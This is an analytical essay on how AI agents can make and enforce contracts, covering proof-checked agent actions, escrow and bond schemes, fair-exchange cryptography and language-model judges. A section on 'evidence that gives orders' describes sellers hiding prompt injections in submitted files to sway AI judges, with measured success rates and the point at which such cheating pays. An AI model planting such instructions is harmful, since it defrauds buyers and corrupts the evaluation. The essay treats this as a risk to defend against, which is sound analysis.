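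The three-city trip would satisfy the contract as written, because the contract's goal requires a hotel for each night but does not name a destination. The terms also do not require bookings that the family can cancel, so if the consulate refuses the visa, the family gets the €300 refunded but could still owe up to €2,000 for rooms.

Some of the assumptions can have strong support. For the budget, the Airlock records each payment order and its maximum amount before sending it, and the recorded maximums stay within €2,000. As long as the payment provider never charges more than an order's maximum, the family's charges also stay within €2,000, even if some arrive after the contract has closed.

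A hotel booking is less secure because an authentic confirmation proves only that the booking service sent it, and the hotel might still give the room away. The Airlock therefore depends on outside reports, as a smart contract does, but it also controls the agent's own actions.

The contract also needs a judgment of whether a hotel is good, which no formula can make. The parties appoint an "expert" to make it. In this example the expert is a judge model with a fixed prompt that looks at photos and reviews, but a human reviewer could fill the role. The contract treats the expert's recorded verdict as the truth, so the theorem guarantees a rating of at least 7 but doesn't guarantee that the hotel is pleasant. A hotel could write its description to get a favorable verdict from the model, and knowing the model and prompt in advance would make that easier. The paper recommends testing the expert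 on misleading examples before signing, but reports no such tests.

The paper covers one agent working under one contract, and leaves chains of subcontracts and multiple agents with shared resources to a second paper. That is a serious limitation for contracts between agents, where both sides often have work to do. In the dataset order, the buyer might have to supply the raw data before the seller can start. The paper also doesn't measure how often agents find proofs in time or what the proofs cost. Proofs about sums and recorded ratings should be easy for current systems, so the harder part is probably writing clauses that rule out the three-city trip.

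### One evaluator, no appeal

A simpler approach is to let the agent work freely and check what it delivers. Two recent proposals do this, but neither is an adopted standard. One is a draft for the Ethereum blockchain, and the other is a single-author Internet-Draft that expires on 28 January 2027. Internet-Drafts are working documents that last at most six months and, according to their standard notice, should be cited only as work in progress.

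*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft Ethereum standard, gives the decision to a single evaluator. The buyer names the evaluator when it creates the job, and later deposits the price. The seller submits a reference to its work, such as a hash. The evaluator then either approves the job, which pays the seller, or rejects it, which refunds the buyer. Neither side can appeal. The basic design also doesn't allow partial payment, so a seller that delivers a file with a few bad rows gets either the full price, less any fees, or nothing.

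If the evaluator hasn't acted by the expiry date, anyone can trigger a refund, even if the seller has already submitted its work. A buyer who has received the file could then keep both the file and the $1,000. The evaluator can also reject a job before the seller submits anything, by which time the seller may have spent most of its $600. And the draft lets the buyer be its own evaluator, which brings back the original dilemma.

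The sample code published with the draft has problems of its own. It pays the evaluator's fee only for approvals, so with a 2% fee the evaluator would earn $20 for passing the dataset and nothing for rejecting it. An administrator can change the fees until approval, up to a combined 100% of the price, and can replace the program. The draft requires the buyer to state the expected price when depositing the money, so that nobody can change the price at the last moment, but the sample code omits this check. A firm could fix all of these problems, but someone would have to read the code before the firm used it.

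In the online discussion of *ERC-8183*, one contributor suggests that evaluators should put up a stake that they can lose. The system would assign evaluators partly at random so that the buyer could not choose a friend. The contributor notes that the loss has to exceed the gain from corruption. In the dataset order, a seller with nothing to deliver would pay up to $1,000 for a false approval. If a later review caught a quarter of such bribes, the stake would have to exceed $4,000. The draft has no procedure for such a review.

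### Pay now, challenge later

The Internet-Draft *PACT* (Sharma, 2026) favours the seller when nobody acts. The buyer puts the price in escrow, and the seller posts a bond, which it loses if it breaks the contract. The seller normally gets paid on delivery, and a challenge period begins. During that period, anyone can submit evidence of a breach, but they must put up a stake, which they lose if the challenge fails.

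Which evidence counts depends on the method the contract specifies. It may be a failed re-run of the work, an invalid hardware report, a failed cryptographic proof, or a ruling by a panel. Panel members stake money too, and those on the losing side forfeit it. This discourages careless votes but also rewards members for guessing how the others will vote.

If a challenge succeeds, the service that handles the escrow takes the seller's bond and recovers whatever part of the payment the seller has not spent. That qualification makes a large difference to the bond. If a cheating seller can spend the $1,000 at once, the bond must be as large as any other penalty for not delivering, which means more than $1,200 if challengers catch half of all empty files. If the $1,000 stays recoverable throughout the challenge period, the seller risks the payment as well. Let *q* be the chance that someone catches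 an empty file, and *B* the bond. Cheating then earns 1,000(1 − *q*) − *qB* on average, compared with $400 for honest work, so the bond deters it only if

*B* > 600/*q* − 1,000.

When half of all empty files are caught, any bond above $200 is enough. Sellers may dislike waiting for their money, but many would probably prefer that to posting a bond larger than the price.

A bond does little to compensate a cheated buyer. A successful challenger gets its checking costs back, plus a bounty limited to a small fraction of the bond, and the rest must go to a neutral destination. This stops the buyer from profiting much from a false accusation, but if the seller has already spent the $1,000, the buyer recovers almost nothing.

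If sellers rarely cheat, checkers rarely earn a bounty and may stop checking, which makes cheating attractive again. Sharma calls this the verifier's dilemma. Suppose that checking the dataset costs $20, which a successful challenger gets back, and the bounty is $60. If a fraction *f* of files are bad, an outsider gains 60*f* − 20(1 − *f*) dollars per check on average, so checking is worthwhile only if at least a quarter of files are bad. The buyer could also recover its $1,000, so checking is worthwhile for the buyer even if only 2% of files are bad. Outsiders often could not check at all, because the signed contract contains only a hash of the task and the parties may keep the contents private.

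The definition of success is another weak point. Each task has a description in ordinary language and a separate acceptance test, which governs if the two conflict. This prevents arguments over wording, but if the description asks for a file without missing values and the test checks only for duplicates, a seller could leave every missing value in place and still be entitled to payment. Buyers should therefore review the test at least as carefully as the description.

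### Proof of the wrong thing

Even a perfect check is useless if it doesn't cover the point in dispute. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, shows this with a mathematical model of a seller's pricing agent and a buyer's purchasing agent. The paper has no experiment. The seller promises to leave the buyer a share η of the item's value, and the buyer insists on a share σ, but each agent applies its rule to its own estimate of that value. If the seller's estimate is *m*ˢ and the buyer's is *m*ᴮ, they can trade only when

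(1 − η)*m*ˢ ≤ (1 − σ)*m*ᴮ.

A buyer and seller can therefore fail to reach a deal even when they follow identical rules. Suppose a dataset is equally likely to be worth $1,000 or $3,000 to the buyer. The seller has evidence pointing to $3,000 that is right 78% of the time, so it estimates the value at $2,560. The buyer has separate evidence pointing to $1,000 that is right 72% of the time, so it estimates $1,560. If both rules leave the buyer 20% of the estimated value, the seller asks for $2,048 and the buyer will pay at most $1,248.

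Xie distinguishes two kinds of attestation, or verifiable evidence, that the seller might provide. Attestation of execution proves that the seller's agent followed its pricing rule. Here it would confirm that $2,048 is 80% of $2,560, which the buyer may never have doubted, and there would still be no deal. Attestation of signals proves what information the seller's agent had. A buyer who combined that information with its own would estimate the value at about $2,160 and pay up to about $1,730, which is closer but still too low. The firms can trade only if the seller also takes the buyer's evidence into account. Both rules then give a price of about $1,730.

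In other disputes, the buyer needs attestation of execution. If the buyer suspects that the seller's agent ignored the promised rule and charged as much as it could, proof that the rule ran would settle the matter, but proof of the seller's information would not. Neither kind of attestation helps if the firms simply want different shares, with η below σ.

More verification can hurt the buyer, because proof that the seller has strong evidence of a high value can justify a higher price. But proof that the seller follows a restrained rule can let both firms relax their instructions. In one of Xie's numerical examples, the buyer demands 25% of the estimated value without attestation but only 5% with it. This result depends on assuming that all of the seller's restraint counts towards future business with attestation, compared with 20% without it. The example shows that the effect is possible,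 but gives little indication of its size in practice.

### Which faults would get through?

Suppose the dataset has 10,000 customer records, and the contract defines "cleaned" as having no duplicate rows and no missing values. Each method would catch different faults.

| Method | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Smart contract that checks a hash | A missing, late or altered file | Anything wrong with the contents of the submitted file |
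| Proof-carrying contract with the definition as its goal | Duplicate rows and missing values | Invented values, or one customer under two spellings |
| Evaluator who reads 100 random rows | Common faults that are visible in a row | Rare faults, and anything a careless or bribed evaluator lets through |
| Bond and a re-run of the agreed program | Output that differs from the program's | Errors in the program or the source data, and faults that nobody challenges in time |
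| Attestation of execution | A seller that skipped or changed the program | Errors in the program or the source data |
| Attestation of signals | Source data that did not come from the agreed supplier | False records from that supplier, and mistakes made during cleaning |

An evaluator that reads only a sample of the rows can easily miss faults. If 1% of the 10,000 rows are faulty, a sample of 100 misses all of them 37% of the time. If only ten rows are faulty, it misses them all about 90% of the time. A program can check every row for duplicates and gaps, so the evaluator should spend its time on faults that need judgment.

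A re-run works only if the cleaning program gives the same output every time. If the seller's agent uses a language model to decide whether "J. Smith" and "John Smith" are the same person, a second run may give a different answer even though the seller did nothing wrong. The contract would then need to allow some differences or have an evaluator look at the disputed rows.

None of these checks would reveal that the seller had sold a second copy to a competitor. A proof-carrying contract could forbid the agent from sending the file to anyone else, but this would only help if no copy existed outside the Airlock, and a seller that cleaned its own data would usually have one.

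For a $1,000 order, a sensible combination would be an automatic test of every row, an evaluator's review of a small sample, and a few days in escrow during which the buyer can object. If the evaluator charged $50, the firms could afford this out of their $900 gain. The buyer still wouldn't know whether the phone numbers work. Somebody would have to call some of them to find out, and at $2 a call, a sample of 100 would cost $200. The buyer might reasonably pay for that only with a new supplier.

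## What must both sides be able to rely on in the third party?

An evaluator could copy the dataset and an escrow holder could keep the $1,000, so the firms need reasons to trust the third party too, and a way to find out if it cheats. Cryptographers have studied a narrow version of this problem since about 1980, in which two parties swap digital items and the third party has very little to judge. This makes it easier to see exactly what the two parties have to trust the third party with.

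### A swap that cannot end halfway

In a fair exchange, either both sides get what they were promised or neither does. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, define it for two parties who each hold an item and a description of the item they want. A protocol, meaning a fixed set of rules for exchanging messages, has to meet three requirements:

- **Effectiveness:** if both sides follow the rules, both items match their descriptions and neither side wants to stop, each gets the other's item.
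- **Termination:** a side that follows the rules always reaches an end, either success or cancellation.
- **Fairness:** if one side cheats or an item does not match, no honest side gains or loses anything valuable.

Pagnia and colleagues rank a right to sue afterwards as a weaker kind of fairness than any guarantee the system can enforce by itself. For a $1,000 order, that right is worth almost nothing.

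Two parties alone cannot guarantee a fair exchange. Even and Yacobi proved this in 1980, and their argument applies to the dataset sale. Suppose the firms had a fair protocol without a third party. It has to end, so some message must be the first that lets the buyer open the file. A distrustful seller sends that message only if it already has the money, but a dishonest seller with the money could stop before sending it. If the buyer gets the file first, it could likewise stop before paying. Adding more messages or using smarter agents only changes when this opportunity arises.

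A faster or more punctual network does not help either. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that even when a network has known time limits on messages, a fair exchange needs an identified participant that everyone can trust beforehand.

The firms could settle for a weaker guarantee. In some protocols, the two sides reveal secret keys to each other one bit at a time, so whoever stops early is only about one bit ahead. The other side can guess the missing bits with at most about twice as much work as the side that stopped. But a firm with 1,000 times the computing power can search for about ten more missing bits in the same time, so it can stop while the other firm still has too many bits left to guess. Other protocols reduce the chance of an unfair ending to about 1/*n* by using *n* rounds of messages, so a 1% risk requires about 100 rounds. Pagnia and colleagues consider these impractical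 because they need special kinds of items or unusual networks.

### A third party that usually does nothing

The simplest solution is an escrow holder that takes in both the file and the money, but it has to be available for every sale, and it sees every file. In 1997, Asokan, Schunter and Waidner proposed an "optimistic" protocol, in which the third party acts only if something goes wrong. For the dataset, a version that Pagnia and colleagues describe would run like this:

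1. The firms agree on a description of the file, a price and a third party.
2. The seller encrypts the file with a new key and locks a copy of the key so that only the third party can open it. It sends the buyer the encrypted file, the locked key and a signed statement that ties both to the description and price.
3. The buyer checks the signature and pays $1,000.
4. The seller sends the key, and the buyer opens the file.

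If the seller takes the money and never sends the key, the buyer shows the third party the signed statement, the locked key and the payment. The third party checks that the seller has been paid and unlocks the key. The seller therefore gains nothing by withholding the key, and the third party doesn't need to know anything about data cleaning.

A bad file is harder to deal with. If the key opens an empty file, the third party has to compare the contents with the description and reverse the payment. This works only if the payment is reversible and the description is precise enough to check. Pagnia and colleagues point out that separate parties could handle the exchange and the checking. That would suit the dataset order, since almost any reliable server can unlock a key but few can judge whether a file is "cleaned".

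The buyer can also delay payment indefinitely after step 2, and the seller can't tell whether the buyer has quit or the network is slow. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, solve this problem for a swap of signatures by letting either side force a prompt, fair ending through the third party. The third party has to remember which exchanges it has cancelled, or the other side could complete a cancelled exchange later. Their proof assumes that the third party is honest and eventually answers.

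### Ten properties and how to test them

That assumption is broad, so the table breaks it into properties that the firms could test before they sign, and adds others that matter once the third party also mediates or judges.

| Property | What it means | Test | Way to secure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Both sides get what they were promised, or neither does | Stop the exchange after each message and see who holds what | Give the third party a locked key before the buyer pays |
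| Timely completion | An honest side can always end the exchange | Have the other side go silent | A right to cancel |
| Neutrality | The ruling does not depend on whom it favours | Swap the names, the order of the arguments and the agents' models | A judge unrelated to either agent |
| Confidentiality | Neither side learns the other's secrets | Give the mediator a false limit and see whether the other side's offers react | Disclosure after the price is fixed |
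| Competence | Rulings match those of people who know the field | Try old disputes with known answers | Narrow questions, with programs for whatever they can check |
| Resistance to manipulation | Only relevant facts can change the ruling | Add irrelevant instructions to the evidence | Evidence in a fixed format |
| Resistance to collusion | Neither side can secretly arrange the ruling | Compare rulings for firms with and without ties to the judge | Separate powers and judges picked at random |
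| Availability | Every request eventually gets an answer | Switch off the server during a dispute | Backups and permanent records |
| Accountability | A cheated side can prove misconduct | Stage a false ruling and see whether an outsider can detect it | Signed rulings with the evidence attached |
| Abuse-freeness | Neither side can prove to an outsider that it alone decides whether the contract takes effect | Show a half-signed contract to a rival buyer | Signatures that convince only the other side |

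A third party should pass these tests with many users at once. *Optimistic Fair Exchange in a Multi-user Setting*, by Dodis, Lee and Yum, presents a protocol that is provably secure for one pair of users but insecure with many. A successful trial with one buyer and one seller is therefore weak evidence that a third party will be reliable in a marketplace.

### Half-signed contracts and missing records

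Signing a contract is also an exchange, and someone has to sign first. Suppose the buyer has signed to pay $1,000 while the seller can still either complete the contract or cancel it. The seller could show the buyer's signature to a rival buyer and ask for $1,100. Garay, Jakobsson and MacKenzie, in *Abuse-Free Optimistic Contract Signing*, call a protocol abuse-free if neither side can ever prove to an outsider that it can choose between completing and cancelling the contract. Removing the choice itself is harder, because in every fair and timely optimistic protocol, a side that waits patiently before calling the third party gives the other side some advantage.

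Garay and colleagues use a "private contract signature". In effect, the buyer signs the statement "either the buyer or the seller signed this". The seller knows it didn't sign, so it knows the buyer did. A rival can't tell which of them signed, because the seller could have produced the signature itself. If the deal goes ahead, the buyer can convert the signature into an ordinary one that convinces everybody, and the third party can do so in a dispute. Agents that put an ordinary signature on every message, even just to keep good records, give each other proof that would also convince a rival.

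The protocol is also meant to let the two firms prove misconduct by the third party. For example, if the third party signs one message that cancels the contract and another that completes it, anyone can see the contradiction. But in some cases, the published version let a corrupt or careless third party cheat one side and leave it without proof, so the protocol needed repairs.

A language model acting as a judge is harder to hold to account, because it can give plausible reasons for a bad ruling. The firms should at least record the model version, the prompt and the evidence. *RAILS* (2026), a design for settling trades between agents, requires every significant payment to rest on evidence of an allowed kind. An outsider can check whether a payment meets this rule without agreeing with the verdict. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a right to dispute an AI judge's decisions, with stakes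 set so that a trader gains on average only by knowing that the judge was wrong. The paper still describes the judge as a central point of failure.

Availability also depends on records. Pagnia and colleagues conjecture that the third party needs permanent storage and must eventually answer every request. *A fair protocol for signing contracts* requires less of its judge, who rules by a simple calculation, never consults earlier verdicts and is not contacted if both sides are honest. A backup could easily take over from such a judge. If the protocol included a right to cancel, this would be harder, because a backup that didn't know about a cancellation might complete the deal.

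### Does an AI judge favour its relatives?

Neutrality is difficult when a language model judges another model's work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models judge each other's output against checklists, much as an evaluator would check a file against a contract. For a set of programming problems, the judges had to say whether a program would pass particular tests, and the researchers knew the right answers. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing programs about 20 times as often as those from unrelated models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ratio was 1.8, and Qwen 235B showed no clear preference for its own programs.

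The 20-fold figure is less serious than it sounds, because 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. A strong programmer's mistakes may also be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and to zero in the easiest one. On simple instructions such as "no commas", most judges' preference for their own work was small enough to be due to chance. On medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100.

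Judges can also favour models from the same company. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 judgments from four older families of open models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. No judge scored its own answers. A model's support was 6.7 percentage points higher from judges in its own family than from other judges, and this gap ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across families. This may be largely because judges could predict text from their own family more easily. Adjusting for that reduced the measured effect by 61%.

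Hiding the names may do little to reduce the bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested judges on medical answers, it removed only about 8%. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that the preference disappeared when ten models judged lists of story requirements picked from a shared pool instead of each other's writing. Those judges still raised the score of anything labelled as their own and lowered the score of anything labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no sign of family preference in the three families it checked.

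These results are consistent if judges respond mainly to style when they don't know the author. A table of customer records has little style compared with an agent's argument that the table counts as "cleaned". The firms should therefore show the judge the rows and a short form with fixed fields, without names or free-form arguments. They should also choose a judge from a model family that neither agent uses. This is easy to do, although some bias may remain because most companies train their models on similar text.

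The order of the arguments can matter even more than family ties. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the judges changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. They chose whichever answer came first 77.8% of the time. Running each dispute in both orders and accepting only consistent rulings would remove the advantage of going first, but with these judges it would leave more than half of disputes undecided.

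### Competence depends on the question

A neutral judge can still be wrong. *Judge AI* (2026) compared how GPT, professional judges and students handled a legal case, and concluded that GPT was a worse judge than the professionals. The study used one case and a few standard models, so it can't support a general ranking.

AI judges look better when the question is factual. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) examined disputed bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where holders of a digital token vote on contested outcomes. Language models that could look up public information closely matched the final rulings. They could not predict from the wording of the rules which bets would be disputed, because most disputes arose from late or conflicting news. Clearer wording therefore won't prevent every dispute over the dataset, since the firms could agree on what "a working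 phone number" means and still disagree about whether a particular number works.

Rewording the judge's prompt can also change the verdict, even when the meaning stays the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), such rewording reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a contract should specify the exact prompt as well as the model. Otherwise, whoever writes the prompt could try several versions and keep the one that favours a particular client.

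A judge may also be too lenient, which favours bad sellers. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models with human reviewers on 898 papers submitted to AI conferences and found that the models overrated the weaker papers. Llama 3.3 70B scored papers between 1.5 and 2.4 points higher than people did on a ten-point scale, while GPT-5.4 was about half a point stricter than people at two of the three conferences. Before signing, a firm can measure a judge's leniency by testing it on files with known faults. The test should include poor files as well as good ones, because a lenient judge looks accurate if almost everything deserves to pass.

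### Evidence that gives orders

A seller could try to manipulate an AI judge with a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in the file the seller submits. Li and colleagues tested this on models that rated research papers, using an instruction that the models could read but people could not see. It raised some weak papers' ratings high enough for acceptance, although the effect varied sharply between model families. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, now treats such hidden instructions as research misconduct. A contract could likewise treat them as a breach, whether or not they worked.

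More recent judges often resist manipulation. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared ordinary language models with "decision models", which choose an answer directly instead of writing one. The study planted a false note from an evaluator in the text being judged. Ordinary models mostly ignored it, and Claude Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because it counted the note against the answer that contained it. The note reversed at most 4.7% of verdicts for each of five decision models, but 23.3% and 49.0% for two others, Jev 1.14 and Mercury-Decide.

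The dataset order shows when such rates make cheating profitable. Suppose the judge would otherwise catch every empty file, and a caught seller loses only the sale. If the hidden instruction works with probability *q*, an empty file earns the seller 1,000*q* dollars on average, compared with $400 for honest work. Cheating pays once *q* exceeds 40%. Mercury-Decide's rate is above that threshold. Jev 1.14's rate is below it, but would still tempt a seller who makes only $200 from an honest sale.

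Even a 4.7% success rate is too high if sellers can keep trying. If each attempt were independent, at least one in ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time. The contract should therefore limit resubmissions, penalize planted instructions and give the judge as little free text as possible. Where the clauses allow it, a fixed program such as the proof-checking Airlock is safer, because no instruction in the file can make it accept an invalid proof. Automatic penalties are risky, because a buyer that supplied the raw data could have planted the instruction itself to get the seller's work rejected.

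### Leaks without words

A mediator can reveal a secret without stating it. Suppose it hears both limits in the dataset order and always proposes the midpoint, $1,050. The buyer, whose own limit is $1,500, can work out that the seller's is $600. If the mediator instead rounds down to the nearest $100 and proposes $1,000, the buyer learns only that the seller's limit is between $500 and $700. A good mediator may therefore have to make its proposals deliberately imprecise.

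Telling a model to keep secrets is weak protection. *MAGPIE* (2025), a test of agents with private information, gave some agents explicit instructions about what not to reveal, with penalties for revealing it. They leaked less than agents without those instructions, but only by 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These agents were negotiators, and a mediator with no stake in the deal might be more careful. But a mediator also holds both sides' secrets, so a single mistake could do more damage.

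*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) includes a test of whether an agent selling a used car for $15,000 keeps its $12,000 minimum secret when the buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price. The firms could test a mediator in a similar way, but such questions catch only open disclosure. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) notes that limits can also leak through the pattern of an agent's concessions, but it doesn't score these leaks. Current models often fail to exploit a limit even when they know it, so leaks may do less harm today than they will when agents bargain better.

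Changing when the mediator asks questions may work better than asking it to be discreet. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested a mediator that starts work only after the two sides have a deal. Before then, a buyer with an urgent deadline hides it because the seller could use it to charge more. Once the price is settled, revealing the deadline is much safer, and the mediator can use it to improve the other terms. The original deal stands unless both sides accept the replacement. In a procurement experiment that Yang and Nyarko cite in support, 94% of winning suppliers recommended the buyer's preferred location after the auction, compared with 42% of bidders before it.

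In one experiment, pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side in private and proposed a new contract. Both sides accepted it 87% of the time, and their average satisfaction was 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than among pairs without a mediator. The proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added terms that people had left out. Earlier software for improving signed deals did much worse. In one study, only 21 of the 163 pairs whose deals could be improved ended with a better one.

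The result is encouraging, but the participants were told that they were not competing with each other for their bonuses. Rival firms would be more suspicious. The mediator's secrecy also matters more when firms expect to trade again. They then have a reason to stay quiet even after signing, because a deadline revealed this month could raise next month's price.

The third party must also protect the file during testing. If the buyer writes the acceptance test and the third party runs it, the test program could send the buyer a copy of the file and then report a failure. Pagnia and colleagues suggest that the third party use tests from its own library or run outside tests in an environment that blocks communication. The second option allows more detailed tests, but it rules out any check that needs an outside source.

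### One model on every side

Suppose the buyer's agent, the seller's agent and the judge all run on the same model. If that model wrongly reads "no missing values" as allowing blank fields, the agents will agree, the judge will confirm their reading and nobody will notice until the buyer opens the file. This can happen without collusion, and their agreement may even look like evidence that the contract is clear, because three supposedly independent readers understood it the same way.

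A panel of judges helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If half of each judge's errors come from a flaw that affects all three at once, the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time. If they share every error, the panel is no more accurate than one judge and costs three times as much.

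Panels help but do not solve the problem. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five model families was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, though some remained. Including accurate judges contributed more to these gains than variety did. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of their panel changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel that weighted the families equally, so whoever chooses the judges partly controls the result. Their panel matched the agreed human answer only 57.1% of the time, whereas always giving the most common answer would have scored 42.1%. These were older models on an ambiguous task, where the human reviewers agreed with each other on only two-thirds of the items.

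Deliberate collusion needs other defences. A seller might pay the judge's operator, or the operator might own one of the firms. Assigning judges at random and keeping the judge separate from the escrow holder both help, but not if one company runs all the judges and the escrow holder under different brand names. The firms should therefore ask who controls each model, prompt and server.

### When the properties conflict

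Several of these protections conflict. Public records make misconduct easier to prove, but a public record of the dataset dispute could expose customer data and both firms' limits. As a compromise, the third party could publish a hash of every ruling and its evidence, and open the full record only to an auditor both firms have accepted. The hash would reveal later changes to the record but not evidence left out of it, so each firm should sign what it submitted.

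A panel of varied models reduces shared errors, but if the models come from five companies, all five companies may see the file. For a sensitive dataset, a single judge on a server that the firms control may be better, even if it makes more mistakes. Secure hardware may allow a better compromise. Appeals can correct wrong rulings, but they keep the money frozen for longer.

Pagnia and colleagues observe that firms can know how a third party will behave only through detailed code inspection and secured hardware. Firms usually leave this work to experts, so trusting the third party means trusting the experts. The experts' job is harder when the third party is a language model, because reading the code does not reveal how the model will rule.

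### What the operator gains

The mediator's operator gains power even without breaking a rule. It chooses the model and prompt, sets the fees and decides what happens when nobody acts. It also learns what many firms would have paid or accepted. In the dataset order, it could recommend $700 or $1,400 and both firms would be better off, so neither could tell from that one deal whether the operator had favoured the other.

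An auditor might detect bias across many deals by measuring where each price falls between the seller's limit and the buyer's. Suppose fair prices are equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, and the operator moves prices by 10% of the range in favour of certain clients. The auditor would need roughly 70 of those clients' deals and 70 others to distinguish the bias from chance. It would also need both sides' private limits in every deal, which the mediator had promised to keep secret.

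Legal scholars disagree about whether a promise of loyalty could restrain such an operator. Yang and Nyarko call their mediator an "information fiduciary", meaning it must not use a client's secrets against that client. Khan and Pozen objected in 2019 that a for-profit company can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders, and that the label might mainly help it avoid stricter regulation. Tuch replied in 2021 that the law often deals with people who owe duties to several parties, and that the objection confuses a firm's duties with those of its managers.

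Yang and Nyarko think the objection is weaker for their mediator, because it serves two people in a single sale and does not make money from their information. That is plausible for their experiment, but a commercial mediator would probably serve the same firms repeatedly. It would have a reason to please its largest customers, and it could use what it learned about prices to trade for itself. A flat fee and a ban on trading would remove some of the temptation. A small supplier would still be vulnerable if its biggest customer chose the operator, wrote the prompt and could take its business elsewhere after an unwelcome ruling.

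## Can cryptography, secure hardware or a jointly built agent replace the third party?

A supplier in that position might prefer a contract with no operator. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder set up by the UK government, is paying for attempts to make this possible. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the thesis behind a £49.8 million programme, proposes infrastructure that lets agents make contracts "securely, programmatically, at scale, and without intermediaries".

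### The case for having no intermediary

ARIA objects to intermediaries mainly because they concentrate power. Two agents trading today would probably both use a platform that controls identities, rules and fees and can see everything. An intermediary also costs too much for very small deals, such as a delivery van's agent paying residents' agents for £0.02 of pollution. Some promises are hard to check even with an intermediary. A lender can promise to delete a customer's financial history, but the customer normally can't confirm that it did.

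The programme relies on cryptography, which gives stronger guarantees but is still impractical for many uses, and secure hardware, which already works for similar purposes but gives weaker guarantees. ARIA therefore suggests using hardware for low-stakes deals now, and keeping cryptography for high-stakes deals that need little computation or can tolerate delay. It also argues that this work can go ahead even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents, presumably because the tools limit what an agent can do and don't depend on its good behaviour.

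ARIA plans to test these tools in an Arena, a physical site in the UK where agents will run small businesses, trade with each other and operate machines. Some teams will win prizes for running successful businesses and others for breaking into them. ARIA's call for proposals set aside £8 million for the first prizes. The contract to build the site is worth up to £10 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Scaling Trust Arena*. ARIA had planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to launch it in early 2027. Until then, the case for doing without intermediaries rests on theory and some small projects.

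### Agents that write their own contracts

Two of those projects ran between December 2025 and February 2026. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes one in which two language-model agents negotiated an agreement, wrote it as a smart contract and put it on a blockchain. Marro says such enforcement "cannot be undermined", which is too strong. A blockchain can guarantee that a contract's code runs as written, but the code may still contain a mistake that lets someone take the money. Schneier's *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* discusses a benchmark built from 405 smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025, and argues that a human process is "a security feature".

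The code also has to match what the agents agreed. In the board game that Wyse and colleagues used, a judge model turned each negotiation into code, and both players had to accept the code before it took effect. That is a reasonable safeguard when the code only lists a few squares, but a much weaker one for a long program, because an agent that can miss an error when writing code can also miss it when reading code. Marro gives no figures for how often the deployed code matched the deal.

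The other project produced Pact, a language for agreeing on a protocol before running it. It has no connection with Sharma's PACT draft. Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues (2026), in *Pact: A Choreographic Language for Agentic Ecosystems*, start from an existing technique in which one program describes a whole exchange of messages. A compiler splits it into a separate program for each side, and guarantees that the two sides never end up waiting for each other forever. Pact adds three things:

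- the choices each agent makes, such as what price to ask
- what each agent values, such as the quality of a book
- facts that neither side controls, such as how good the book actually is

These additions turn the protocol into a formal game, so each agent can add its private beliefs and calculate whether taking part is worthwhile. In a test with a bookseller, a naive buyer took a high price as a sign of quality, so a seller that anticipated this charged a high price for any book. As the simulated buyer reasoned further ahead, the price influenced it less.

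Agreeing on a protocol doesn't make anyone follow it. In the compiled bookseller program, the seller sends the book before receiving the money, so it takes the same risk as the dataset seller. Pact treats the price and the buyer's acceptance as choices but not the payment, so its analysis would miss a buyer that accepts, takes the book and doesn't pay. A designer could add that choice, which would reveal the problem but not solve it. Pact is also at an early stage, and its developers haven't yet given it a formal semantics.

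### Computing with secrets

ARIA's plan for its tools includes an approach that cryptographers have used since the 1980s. One component designs a protocol as if a trusted third party existed, and another looks for cryptography that gives the same result without one. The general method for replacing the third party is secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result from their private data without revealing it to each other.

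Suppose three firms paid $900, $1,000 and $1,400 for similar datasets and want to know the average price without revealing what each paid. Each firm splits its price into three numbers that look random but add up to the price when only the last four digits of any sum are counted. It keeps one number and sends one to each of the other firms.

| | Held by firm A | Held by firm B | Held by firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
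| A splits $900 | 4,200 | 8,100 | 8,600 |
| B splits $1,000 | 7,500 | 300 | 3,200 |
| C splits $1,400 | 2,600 | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| Column total, last four digits | 4,300 | 7,400 | 1,600 |

The firms then announce their column totals, which add up to 13,300. The last four digits give $3,300, so the average is $1,100. Firm B has seen only one random-looking piece of A's price, from which it can learn nothing. With a few more messages, the firms can also multiply hidden numbers, and addition and multiplication are enough for any computation.

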